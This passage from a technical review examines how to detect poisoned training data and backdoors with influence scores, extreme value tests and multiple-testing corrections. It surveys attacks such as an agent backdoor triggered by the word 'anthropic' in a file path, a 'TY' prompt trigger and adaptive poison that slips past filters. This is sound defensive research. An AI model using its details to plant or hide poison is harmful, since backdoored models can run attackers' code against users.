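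A screen therefore needs both comparisons. If it used only f-INE, it would flag legitimate examples in every clean dataset, such as the only document about a rare topic. The extreme value test alone could flag an example whose apparent influence disappears in the next training run. Fitting the test's null distribution to scores from the same run would prevent most of these false alarms, because the null would then include the same kind of noise as the score being tested. But this noise would also widen the null, so the screen would miss more poisoned examples.

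### A null from several seeds

Nobody appears to have published a test of the maximum that accounts for training randomness. One could start with the following procedure, which corrects for the search over examples:

1. Train R models on the same data with different seeds, and estimate the influence of every example in each.
2. Average each example's estimates over the R models, and record the largest average.
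3. Choose some of the models, reverse the sign of all their estimates, and find the largest average again. Do this for every possible choice of models.
4. Take as the p-value the share of choices, including the original one with no reversals, in which the largest average is at least as high as the original.

A sign-flip test reverses the signs of all of a model's influence estimates together, which preserves the dependence between examples. If no example had any influence and the errors were symmetric around zero, every pattern of signs across the models would be equally probable. With R models there are 2^R patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is about 3% with five models and 0.1% with ten. The test can't detect errors that are the same in every run, such as a missing factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage.

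A small p-value here means only that some influence is repeatable. To test whether it is excessive, the defender needs maxima from clean data. With 99 trusted datasets of the same size and type, the defender could repeat the first two steps on each and compare the maxima. The smallest possible p-value would be 1%. Using five seeds per dataset would require 500 training runs, including those on the suspect data.

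The number of seeds has to be the same for the suspect and trusted data. In Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, noise makes the standard deviation of the outputs 2.1 times its noise-free value with one seed and 1.3 times with five, so a null distribution estimated from single runs would be much too wide for a five-seed average. Vary and colleagues can remove the effect of noise on a correlation with as few as two seeds per subset, because a correlation depends only on variances and covariances. Their correction does not apply to a maximum, whose distribution also depends on the shape of the tail.

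Measuring influence by retraining would avoid errors in the estimates but take far more computation. With 50 seeds, measuring all 1,024 sequences in the small *LoRIF* dataset would take 51,250 runs, and repeating this for 99 trusted datasets would take about five million in total. Using estimates to pick ten candidates in each dataset, then retraining without each of them in turn, would take fewer runs: 550 per dataset, or 55,000 in all. The retraining should use fresh seeds, because chance probably raised the candidates' estimates with the old ones. Such numbers of runs are conceivable for a small classifier or short fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a large language model.

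Testing groups of related texts requires far fewer runs. Lee and colleagues found that the rankings of single blocks changed with the seed, but the same types of text dominated both ends of the ranking across runs. They also deleted whole types of text, using three seeds for each of six conditions. The model solved none of 200 test problems when trained without worked examples of arithmetic, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Eighteen runs were enough to see that effect, but each deletion removed an eighth of the training blocks. A few hundred poisoned documents would be a tiny part of such a group, and the influence of the ordinary texts could easily hide theirs.

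## Experiments with planted poison

No published study appears to fit an extreme value distribution to influence scores to find poisoned data. Konrad and Kuschnig planted influential examples in simulated regressions, but they did not try their test on an attack or on a neural network. In the most similar experiments, researchers plant poison in a network's training data and choose an output that they know the poison has changed. They then rank all the training examples by estimated influence on that output and check how high the poisoned examples rank.

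These studies usually report precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison), recall (the share of the poison that the method flags), or the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes both over all cut-offs. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking has one about equal to the poison's share of the data.

### Poison that the model predicts with confidence

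In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) showed that standard influence estimates can overlook poison that completely controls an output. They added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained only on the photos classified new zeros almost at random, with an error rate of 47.5%. Networks trained on both the photos and the zeros classified every new zero as an airplane.

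Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 such networks and ranked the training examples by their influence on the classification of a new zero. None of the four existing methods they tried consistently placed planted zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked photos of frogs highest.

The planted zeros scored low because the networks had learned them so well. In a two-class model with the usual logistic loss, an example's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. If p is 0.999 for a planted zero and 0.8 for a photo, the factors are 0.001 and 0.2, so the photo's is 200 times larger regardless of how relevant the photo is to the output. The residuals in the earlier trigger example shrank for the same reason.

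Their remedy is to divide every gradient by its length. The resulting score, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), compares a training example with the target at several saved stages of training:

GAS = Σ (learning rate at stage t) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients at stage t)

GAS ranked the planted zeros higher than any other method. Normalizing the gradients improved all four existing methods, raising the AUPRC 25-fold in one case. Normalization also helped on clean data. When Hammoudeh and Lowd deleted the top-ranked examples for an ordinary photo and retrained, the normalized rankings changed the model's prediction at least as often as the original ones. GAS does not estimate the size of an influence, but this result suggests that the groups it finds do influence the model.

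More accurate estimates for single examples would not have the same benefit. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes an image classifier with 20 poisoned training examples, of which influence functions placed only two in the top 190. When the model was retrained without each poisoned example in turn, many of the deletions had almost as little effect as deleting a clean example, as expected if the poisoned examples mask one another.

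Averaging over training runs helps in some cases. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) averaged influence scores over 20 models. On handwritten digits, every method gave the poisoned examples more influence on average than the clean ones, but on a second dataset only three methods did. Giving poisoned examples a higher average is also a much weaker result than placing one at the top of the ranking.

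### A threshold for normalized scores

Hammoudeh and Lowd also used GAS to identify which inputs an attacker had targeted. For most inputs, the scores of the training examples roughly followed a normal distribution. For a targeted input, the poisoned examples formed a separate cluster with much higher scores.

The method converts each score v into an anomaly score, (v − median)/Q, where Q estimates the standard deviation from the differences between pairs of scores. A single extreme value can distort the mean and standard deviation without limit, whereas the median and Q tolerate contamination of up to half the data. The method then ranks the inputs by their κ-th largest anomaly score and treats the highest-ranked ones as suspected targets.

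This procedure ranks inputs but has no threshold for deciding that an attack has taken place. The theory of maxima can supply one. Suppose the N clean scores are independent and normal, and let λ be the expected number above x, which is N times the probability that a single score exceeds x. The probability that the κ-th largest score exceeds x is approximately

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(κ−1)/(κ−1)!)

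The table gives the resulting 5% thresholds for 25,000 training examples, the size of one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's datasets. These thresholds and the calculations that follow are not from their paper.

| κ | 5% threshold, in robust standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 3.2 |

The usual cut-off of three standard deviations would flag about 34 clean examples per input. The largest clean score has a median of about 4.0.

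A κ above 1 helps detect poison spread over several examples. If an attacker plants 50 examples that each score 4.0, the maximum has a p-value of about 0.55. But ten clean scores above 4.0 would occur by chance only about once in 80 million datasets, so a test with κ = 10 would detect the attack easily. The same test would miss five planted examples however high they scored, because the tenth-largest score would still belong to a clean example. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that attacks with fewer than κ examples are much harder to detect.

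A defender who checks many inputs needs a higher threshold. With 1,000 clean inputs, a threshold of 4.6 would flag about 50 of them. If the inputs' scores were independent, a threshold of about 5.9 would keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

The threshold of 4.6 also depends on the normal curve being accurate for events with a probability of about one in 490,000, which a plot of 25,000 scores cannot confirm. If the scores instead followed Student's t distribution with α = 5, the correct threshold would be about 19, and about 43 clean examples per input would exceed 4.6. One could check this by fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest clean scores, but Hammoudeh and Lowd did not need to because they only compared inputs with one another.

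### Four attacks and an attacker who adapts

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on four published attacks. In the speech attack, a burst of noise makes a model misclassify a spoken digit. In the photo backdoor, the trigger is either a faint noise pattern or a change to one or four pixels. The other two attacks have no trigger. One targets a single phrase in a film review, and the other targets a single photo.

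To remove the poison, the researchers deleted the training examples with the highest anomaly scores for one known target, retrained the model, and repeated this until the model's prediction for that target changed.

| Attack | Planted examples | Share of training data | Attack success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 30 per digit | 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
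| Photo backdoor | 150 | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Film review poison | 50 | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photo poison | 50 | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The film review result is the most impressive because the poison was so rare. The method removed nearly all 50 planted reviews and only about 13 of more than 67,000 clean ones, a precision of roughly 79%. For the photo backdoor, it removed about 131 poisoned and 49 clean images, a precision of 73%.

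The procedure stops only when the attack fails on the chosen target, so the attack always fails there afterwards. Its success rate on other targets is a better measure, and this fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the photo backdoor.

All of these removals started from a genuine target. If a defender started from a clean input by mistake, the procedure would keep deleting data until the model's correct prediction became wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest capping the amount of data the procedure removes and having a person investigate if it reaches the cap.

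They also tested whether GAS could find the targets among other inputs. The ranking was nearly perfect for three attacks, and for the photo poison the true target usually came first. This does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm, because some input ranks first even when every input is clean.

The photo poison was the hardest attack to detect, so Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it with an attacker who knew about the defence. The attacker adjusted the planted images both to change the prediction and to keep their GAS scores low. This reduced the AUPRC for finding the poison only from 0.73 to 0.68. But the attacker had to use an approximation of GAS, and memory limits reduced the attack to 40 planted images. An attacker with more resources might do more damage.

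### Fine-tuned language models

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE, their method that accounts for training randomness, on Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with example answers, then fine-tuned the model on it. On ten test questions per topic, the share of negative responses rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

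For Biden, the top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained just over 60% of the slanted answers, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. About 30 of the 220 examples in f-INE's top fifth were slanted answers about Biden, so its precision was about 14%, compared with 10% for LESS and 4.5% for a random selection from all 1,100 examples. A defender who deleted f-INE's top fifth would lose about 190 other examples and leave about 20 slanted answers in place.

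f-INE did find some poison that LESS missed. One slanted story about Biden's childhood had an f-INE score of 2.64 and ranked in the top tenth, while its LESS score was only 0.04. LESS averages an example's effect over the saved checkpoints, and this story had a strong effect at only a few of them. But the top tenth contains 110 examples, so a place in it does not make an example an outlier.

Methods that compare the model's internal activations have ranked poison much more accurately. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepT, which describes each example by two vectors. One is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the other is the change to that state needed to make the first word of the response more likely. RepT ranks training examples by how similar their vectors are to those of the bad output.

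Three models were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. In one experiment the poison consisted of harmful answers. In the other, the prefix "TY" triggered a response with a different sentiment. The table shows the precision among the 10 and the 250 highest-ranked examples, where a random ranking would score 5%.

| Model | Poison | LESS, top 10 | LESS, top 250 | RepT, top 10 | RepT, top 250 |
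|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 90% | 24% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 98% | 29% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | 96% | 24% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | "TY" backdoor | 12% | 7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "TY" backdoor | 24% | 8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | "TY" backdoor | 6% | 5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Most of the gradient-based methods did little better than chance on the backdoor. One reason may be that short responses have larger gradients, which distorts any ranking that does not correct for length. The same effect could contribute to the heavy tails that other researchers have measured in influence scores.

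RepT measures similarity rather than the effect of removing an example. In the backdoor experiment, every poisoned prompt and every test prompt began with "TY", and no clean prompt did. A method could therefore do very well by finding prompts that share the trigger, without showing that they caused the behaviour. The defender also needs a prompt containing the trigger to start from.

A third approach uses influence only to narrow the search. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned the data used to fine-tune nine models for summarizing documents. They kept the 20% of examples with the most influence, then checked the summaries in those examples for toxic language, factual errors, biased descriptions, or a sentiment opposite to the source's.

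When 10% of the data was poisoned, the top fifth contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack, so at most 43% of the examples in the top fifth were poisoned. In that best case, the content checks raised the precision to 95%. Much of the final accuracy therefore comes from checks designed for the specific attacks in the experiment.

The reported recall for the same case is 93%, which cannot be a share of all the poison, because only 86% of it reached the content checks. If the checks caught 93% of the poison in the top fifth, the overall recall is about 80%. When the attacker spread the poison evenly over high, medium and low levels of influence, the reported recall fell from 90% to 74%.

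### Harmful poison and harmless triggers

Some of the researchers who developed RepT later designed a harder test. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 had a trigger phrase in a prompt marked "Review Set" and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same kind of trigger in a prompt marked "Practice Set" and the correct answer. The remaining 4,000 had no trigger. The model learned the distinction, giving the attacker's answer to 81% of triggered "Review Set" questions while staying about 94% accurate on the control questions.

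A good method should flag the first 500 examples but not the second 500. Ranking examples by the similarity of their internal representations failed to do this. It put 21% of the harmless trigger examples in the top tenth, about twice as many as a random ranking would. This measure was simpler than RepT, so the result does not show that RepT would fail too, but it confirms that a similarity measure can flag examples that share the trigger without causing the poisoned behavior.

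The choice of output mattered as much as the choice of method. The table shows the AUPRC for three of the outputs Li and colleagues tried. The answer score is the model's raw score for the attacker's answer, before conversion to a probability.

| Method | Loss on the full response | Loss on the explanation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
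| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Random ranking | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The poisoned examples had wrong answers but unchanged explanations, so averaging a measure over the whole response weakens the signal. With the answer score, TracIn put almost none of the harmless trigger examples in its top tenth. Deleting that tenth and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as deleting all the poison, even though roughly 79 poisoned examples remained. This is unusually direct evidence that the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour.

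The result depended on the query matching the attack. When the query lacked the trigger, had the wrong context or used the correct answer instead of the attacker's, no choice of output gave an AUPRC above 0.31, and most were close to random. The best method also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which learned the backdoor less reliably, representation similarity scored 0.63 and TracIn only 0.46.

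A defender who does not know the right output may try several, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Li and colleagues compared four methods with four outputs each. If all 16 combinations were independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would flag clean data 56% of the time.

Influence methods can also fail on simple backdoors. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, carried a 3 × 3 pixel pattern and a wrong label. Each of the ten classes had its own pattern, which appeared on 50 images. The influence-based methods did poorly at finding the images responsible for a given error, while a new method based on information theory found nearly all of them.

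### Extreme values in tests of the model itself

Guo, Li and Liu's earlier *AEVA* (2021), short for adversarial extreme value analysis, looks for backdoors in a finished image classifier using only the labels it predicts, without its training data. For each class, the method estimates which small changes to an image would push the classifier towards that class, combines these changes into a map of the image and records the map's highest peak. A backdoor with a small trigger tends to produce an unusually sharp peak for the attacker's class, so the method flags a class whose peak is far above those of the others.

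AEVA takes its maximum over the pixels of this map, whereas Konrad and Kuschnig take theirs over sets of training examples. AEVA can therefore suggest that a model has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets, but it cannot identify the training examples responsible.

Thota and Nilizadeh also test finished models and set their threshold using clean ones. They make small changes to the opening sentences of a document and measure how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out. Clean models had an average sensitivity score of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while models with 10% poisoned data scored above 8. A threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups perfectly.

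This is closer to a calibrated test than any of the influence rankings, but the false alarm rate is still uncertain. One clean model for each combination of the nine architectures and six datasets would make 54 models, and zero false alarms among 54 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

### From a good ranking to a false alarm rate

Even a nearly perfect ranking may not be enough to detect whether a dataset is poisoned. RepT's precision was calculated on its top 250 examples, a cutoff that requires the defender to know that 250 are poisoned. In a clean dataset, the same cutoff would flag 250 harmless examples. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would have to fix a threshold in advance and run the whole procedure on many clean datasets. Even with no false alarms, they would need 59 datasets to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show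 that it is below 1%.

Most of these experiments also used far more poison than a real attacker might need. Poison made up 5% of the data in the RepT backdoor experiment and 10% in the test with harmless triggers. A few hundred documents can be enough to poison a much larger pretraining dataset. The table shows the precision each method would have if 250 poisoned documents were hidden in larger datasets and it kept the error rates from its own experiment. RepT flagged about 0.01% of the clean examples for Llama-2-7B, and TracIn with the answer score flagged about 1.7% of the examples that were not poison.

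| Size of dataset | Precision of TracIn | Precision of RepT |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 72% | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 70% |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 2.3% |

In the largest dataset, RepT would flag about 10,500 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. A defender could flag fewer clean documents by raising the threshold, but an experiment with 4,750 clean examples is too small to show how high it should be. Setting the threshold for 100 million documents requires estimating how often clean documents score far above any in the experiment. Extreme value theory provides a way to estimate this, but none of these studies has tested whether it would be accurate for their scores.

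## From a significant result to a decision about poisoned data

A significant p-value is evidence that a set of examples has more influence than chance would plausibly produce. The defender still has to determine whether the examples are poison and what to do with them. A full screen needs steps before and after the test, and nobody appears to have run all of them on one dataset.

| Step | Evidence so far | Still a proposal |
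|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a behaviour to examine | Rankings find planted examples well when the chosen output matches the attack | Choosing an output without knowing the attack |
| 2. Score every training example | Exact scores in linear regression, useful rankings in fine-tuned models | Relying on the very highest scores in a large model |
| 3. Search for the most influential set | An exact algorithm for a single regression coefficient | A reliable search in neural networks |
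| 4. Compute a p-value | Theory and partial simulations for linear regression | A null distribution for a neural network |
| 5. Inspect the examples and their origin | Case studies of regression datasets | Separating poison from unusual but valid data at scale |
| 6. Retrain without the set | Deletions that ended planted attacks in small or fine-tuned models | Retraining a large pretrained model after each alarm |

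### Which behaviours to examine

A defender who tests a model only on clean inputs can miss a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single planted example can install a backdoor in a linear model and, under further assumptions, in a common type of neural network. If the planted example lies in a direction in which the clean data do not vary, the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model.

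Suppose a ridge regression has a penalty of 1 and a feature that is 0 in all the clean data. An attacker adds one example with a value of 3 for that feature, 0 for every other feature and a label of 1. The feature's coefficient becomes 3/(9 + 1) = 0.3, so the planted example adds 0.9 to the prediction for any triggered input, meaning one where the feature is also 3. Its influence on clean inputs is exactly 0, so no test of clean predictions could find it, however much data the defender had.

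Language models can behave in nearly the same way. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. In one version, a file path containing the word "anthropic" prompted the agent to download and run an attacker's script. The largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. On ordinary command-line tasks the poisoned models never produced the command, and the largest ones averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

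The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It began working during the first round of clean fine-tuning. A defender who scored the pretraining documents by their influence on the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that the finished agent has.

The effect of other poisoned data fades with clean fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias after this fine-tuning, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

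A defender can narrow the search by starting with the most vulnerable inputs. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 attacks, each designed to make an image classifier assign a particular photo of a plane to a particular wrong class. They repeated each attack eight times. About 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

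Clean models helped predict which photos were easier to poison. Attacks on photos that these models often misclassified during training succeeded 94% of the time on average. For photos that they classified reliably, the success rate fell as low as 47% for some classes, which is still too high for a defender to ignore. Xu and colleagues also left out backdoors, whose difficulty depends mainly on the trigger.

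No choice of behaviours covers every attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against all possible backdoors without some assumption about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few values. Their theorem does not rule out detectors aimed at particular kinds of attack. In an influence screen, the defender makes an assumption about the attacker by choosing the list of behaviours.

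### About 1,000 false alarms for 8 real ones

A defender who checks for 100 harmful outputs in each of 1,000 contexts has 100,000 behaviours to test. Suppose attackers have poisoned 10 of them, and the defender tests each behaviour at the 1% level with 80% power. The screen will flag 8 of the 10 poisoned behaviours and about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged behaviours will be poisoned.

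Statisticians have two standard ways to limit this. The first is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false alarm. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, as in the microcredit trials, and gives a threshold of 0.0000005 here. The second is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. To limit that share to 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.1 × i/m, and flags every behaviour up to that rank.

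How much either correction raises the score that a single training example needs depends on the tail of the influence scores. The last two columns below give that required score as a multiple of the typical maximum among a million clean examples. The middle row assumes that 8 poisoned behaviours still pass the stricter threshold.

| Rule | p-value needed | Expected false alarms | Score needed, exponential tail | Score needed, power law with α = 3 |
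|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each behaviour | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 0.000009 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 48 |
| Family-wise error rate of 5% | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 126 |

If the tail is light, correcting for 100,000 tests raises the detection threshold only modestly. But with α = 3, which is close to the values measured in the Cohere language models, a planted document would need an influence 48 or 126 times the typical maximum to be flagged, and very few attacks would reach that.

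P-values this small are also hard to obtain. A defender who compares the observed maximum with maxima from trusted datasets needs about two million such datasets to reach 0.0000005. The alternative is to fit a tail and extrapolate far beyond any score the defender has seen.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or dependent only in certain harmless ways. Tests that share a model and a training set may not meet this condition, because a text with a very large gradient can rank first for many behaviours. A version that allows any dependence is about 12 times stricter for 100,000 tests, almost as strict as Bonferroni.

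Trying several set sizes increases the number of tests. Konrad and Kuschnig point out that their null distribution accounts for the search through all sets of one size, but not for testing several sizes or several coefficients. If the defender tries ten sizes, doubling from 1 to 512, the 100,000 tests become a million. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here, because the best sets of neighbouring sizes overlap heavily. A better method is to record the smallest p-value across the ten sizes and compare it with the smallest p-values from the same search on simulated clean data.

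The defender could instead treat the 1,008 alarms as leads and retest each one by retraining with fresh seeds. If this worked as a second, independent test at the 1% level with 80% power, about 10 false alarms and 6 true ones would remain. But retraining removes only the alarms caused by noisy scores. A rare, valid document with a real effect on the model would be flagged again as easily as a poisoned one.

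### What a flagged set may contain

Konrad and Kuschnig regard influential sets as a natural feature of data, and they do not recommend deleting a set just because its influence is excessive. Their advice has three parts:

- **Investigate.** Find out why the set differs. It may reflect a real difference between groups, poor data quality, a variable missing from the model or an edge case that the model does not cover.
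- **Handle.** Analyse the set separately. Exclude it only if it contains measurement errors or outliers that are irrelevant to the question.
- **Report.** State which examples are in the set, the test result and the decision. If the conclusion depends on the set, give the results with and without it.

They also advise against pulling extreme values towards the rest of the data, because this creates artificial records. The table extends their advice to screening for poisoned data.

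| Explanation | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entry error | The original record has a different value | Correct it |
| Rare but valid data | Independent sources confirm the content | Keep it, and look for more of the same kind |
| Minority group | The influence is ordinary under a null fitted to that group | Keep it, and use the separate null |
| Poison | The text links a trigger to a harmful output, or several examples share a suspicious origin | Set it aside, look for related examples and retrain |

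A document's origin can be misleading, because an attacker can plant text in public comment sections on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues studied this route into training data and found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

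These documents would come from many unrelated and possibly reputable sites. A defender would find nothing wrong by checking only the web addresses, and would have to return to the original pages to see who posted the comments and when. The planted text averaged 38 words, so the rest of the page could dominate the document's influence score.

Automatic deletion discards clean data even when there is no poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) developed a filter that removes suspicious image-text pairs before training. It can be used without knowing how much poison there is, or whether there is any. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data.

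On datasets without poison, TraceGuard still removed 5% to 10% of each collection filtered alone and 20% of a mixture of four. Within the mixture, CC3M, a collection of web images, lost 41% of its examples, compared with 5% when filtered alone, while another collection lost 6%. Li and colleagues caution that removal does not prove that a contributor acted maliciously.

Retraining gives stronger evidence if the defender also retrains after deleting an equal number of random examples. For BadCLIP++, one of the attacks Li and colleagues studied, the success rate was 89% with no deletion, 89% after a random deletion and 4% after TraceGuard deleted the same number of examples, so the choice of examples mattered.

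Accuracy on clean inputs is a less reliable guide. For an attack called Shadowcast, deleting exactly the poisoned examples lowered it from 90% to 70%. A defender might conclude from that drop that they had deleted good data, and put the poison back.

### A few hundred documents in a dataset of any size

Attackers do not need to plant more poison when the training set is larger. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for their gibberish backdoor in training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a standard 600-million-parameter model and about a twentieth of that share for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. They raised perplexity by more than 200 in each case, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text.

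Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The attacker's set has a fixed size while N grows. This is the case where the null distribution for clean sets can keep a heavy, Fréchet-type tail.

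In linear regression, the most influential clean set of a fixed size has less influence as the dataset grows. If α = 3, 20 times as much data reduces that influence by a factor of about seven, while the attack in these experiments stayed equally strong. So if language models behaved like linear regression, the poison's joint influence would stand out more clearly in larger datasets, which would help the defender. Nobody appears to have checked whether language models behave this way.

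Testing sets of documents helps the defender only if the sets are roughly the right size. Suppose a million clean documents have scores that follow a power law with α = 3, in units where the typical maximum is 1. An attacker plants 250 documents that each score only 0.3. About 37 clean documents score higher. If scores are additive, the total for the top k documents is as follows.

| Set size k | Clean total | Standard deviation | Total with poison | Increase in standard deviations |
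|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 50 | 20.3 | 1.9 | 20.6 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 59.5 | 2.5 | 80.6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 3.2 | 199 | 15 |

Tests of up to 50 documents have almost no power, because clean documents fill nearly all of the top places. A test of 250 detects the attack easily. A test of 1,000 looks even better, but it depends more on an accurate estimate of the tail. If the defender used α = 2.7 by mistake, the expected clean total would be too low by 8 for sets of 250 and by 27 for sets of 1,000, and an error of 27 is more than half the size of the poison's effect.

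The calculation also favors the defender because it assumes that every planted document keeps a score of 0.3. When a model has learned a backdoor well, the individual scores and their sum can shrink almost to zero.

The defender also cannot assume that the right set size is about 250. Souly and colleagues studied a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and did not test whether it would survive realistic fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tested this for their agents, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. In one training run with about 500,000 poisoned documents, the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4% of prompts. Plausible set sizes therefore range from a few hundred to several hundred thousand.

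### Attackers who adapt

A test with a low false alarm rate on randomly drawn clean data could still miss, every time, an attacker who deliberately keeps the poison below the threshold. Such an attacker can spread the influence over more examples or distort the scores themselves.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such a distortion in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. When several participants trained a model together, one of them could inflate the measured value of its contribution without reducing the model's accuracy. The scores were for whole participants rather than individual examples, and the aim was to gain credit, not to hide poison. Even so, a defender cannot infer from a model's good performance that the scores are sound.

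Li and colleagues reply that an attacker can hide many things, but not the effect that makes the attack work. Let J measure how strongly a model shows the target behaviour, and let ΔJ be the increase caused by the poison. The attack succeeds if ΔJ is at least κ. They divide the increase into two parts:

ΔJ = R + ε × Σ I(z)

Here ε is the poison's share of the data, and I(z) is the estimated influence of the poisoned examples that share a pattern z, such as a trigger. R is everything the estimates leave out, including interactions between examples. If R is smaller in size than κ, at least one pattern must satisfy

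I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε × number of patterns)

The basic point is true by definition, since ΔJ is the joint influence of all the poison on the target behaviour. The bound is weaker, because an attacker who uses 100 patterns instead of one reduces the influence that any single pattern must have by a factor of 100.

The condition on R can also fail when an attack works. In the earlier example with 100 planted triggers, the joint influence is 0.99. The influence function estimates from the poisoned model add up to only 0.01, so R is 0.98. Estimates from the clean model add up to 100, so R is about −99. If success means raising the prediction by κ = 0.5, the attack succeeds, but in both cases R is too large in magnitude for the bound to guarantee anything.

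Harmless training examples can also have a large joint influence. For example, all the documents about a rare language together have a large influence on how well the model writes it.

TraceGuard looks for indirect signs of influence in the data, such as repeated phrases and images whose neighbours have unrelated texts. Li and colleagues tested the filter against attackers who knew how it worked. The table shows results for one adapted version of each of three attacks, averaged over three training runs.

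| Attack | Poison removed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87% | 4% |
| BadCLIP++, adapted | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100% | 94% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, adapted | 75% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, adapted | 13% | 34% | 16% |

The first two attacks fit the argument, because the changes that reduced detection also ruined the attack. The third is a counterexample, because the adapted poison mostly escaped the filter and was about as effective as before, although its success varied a lot between runs.

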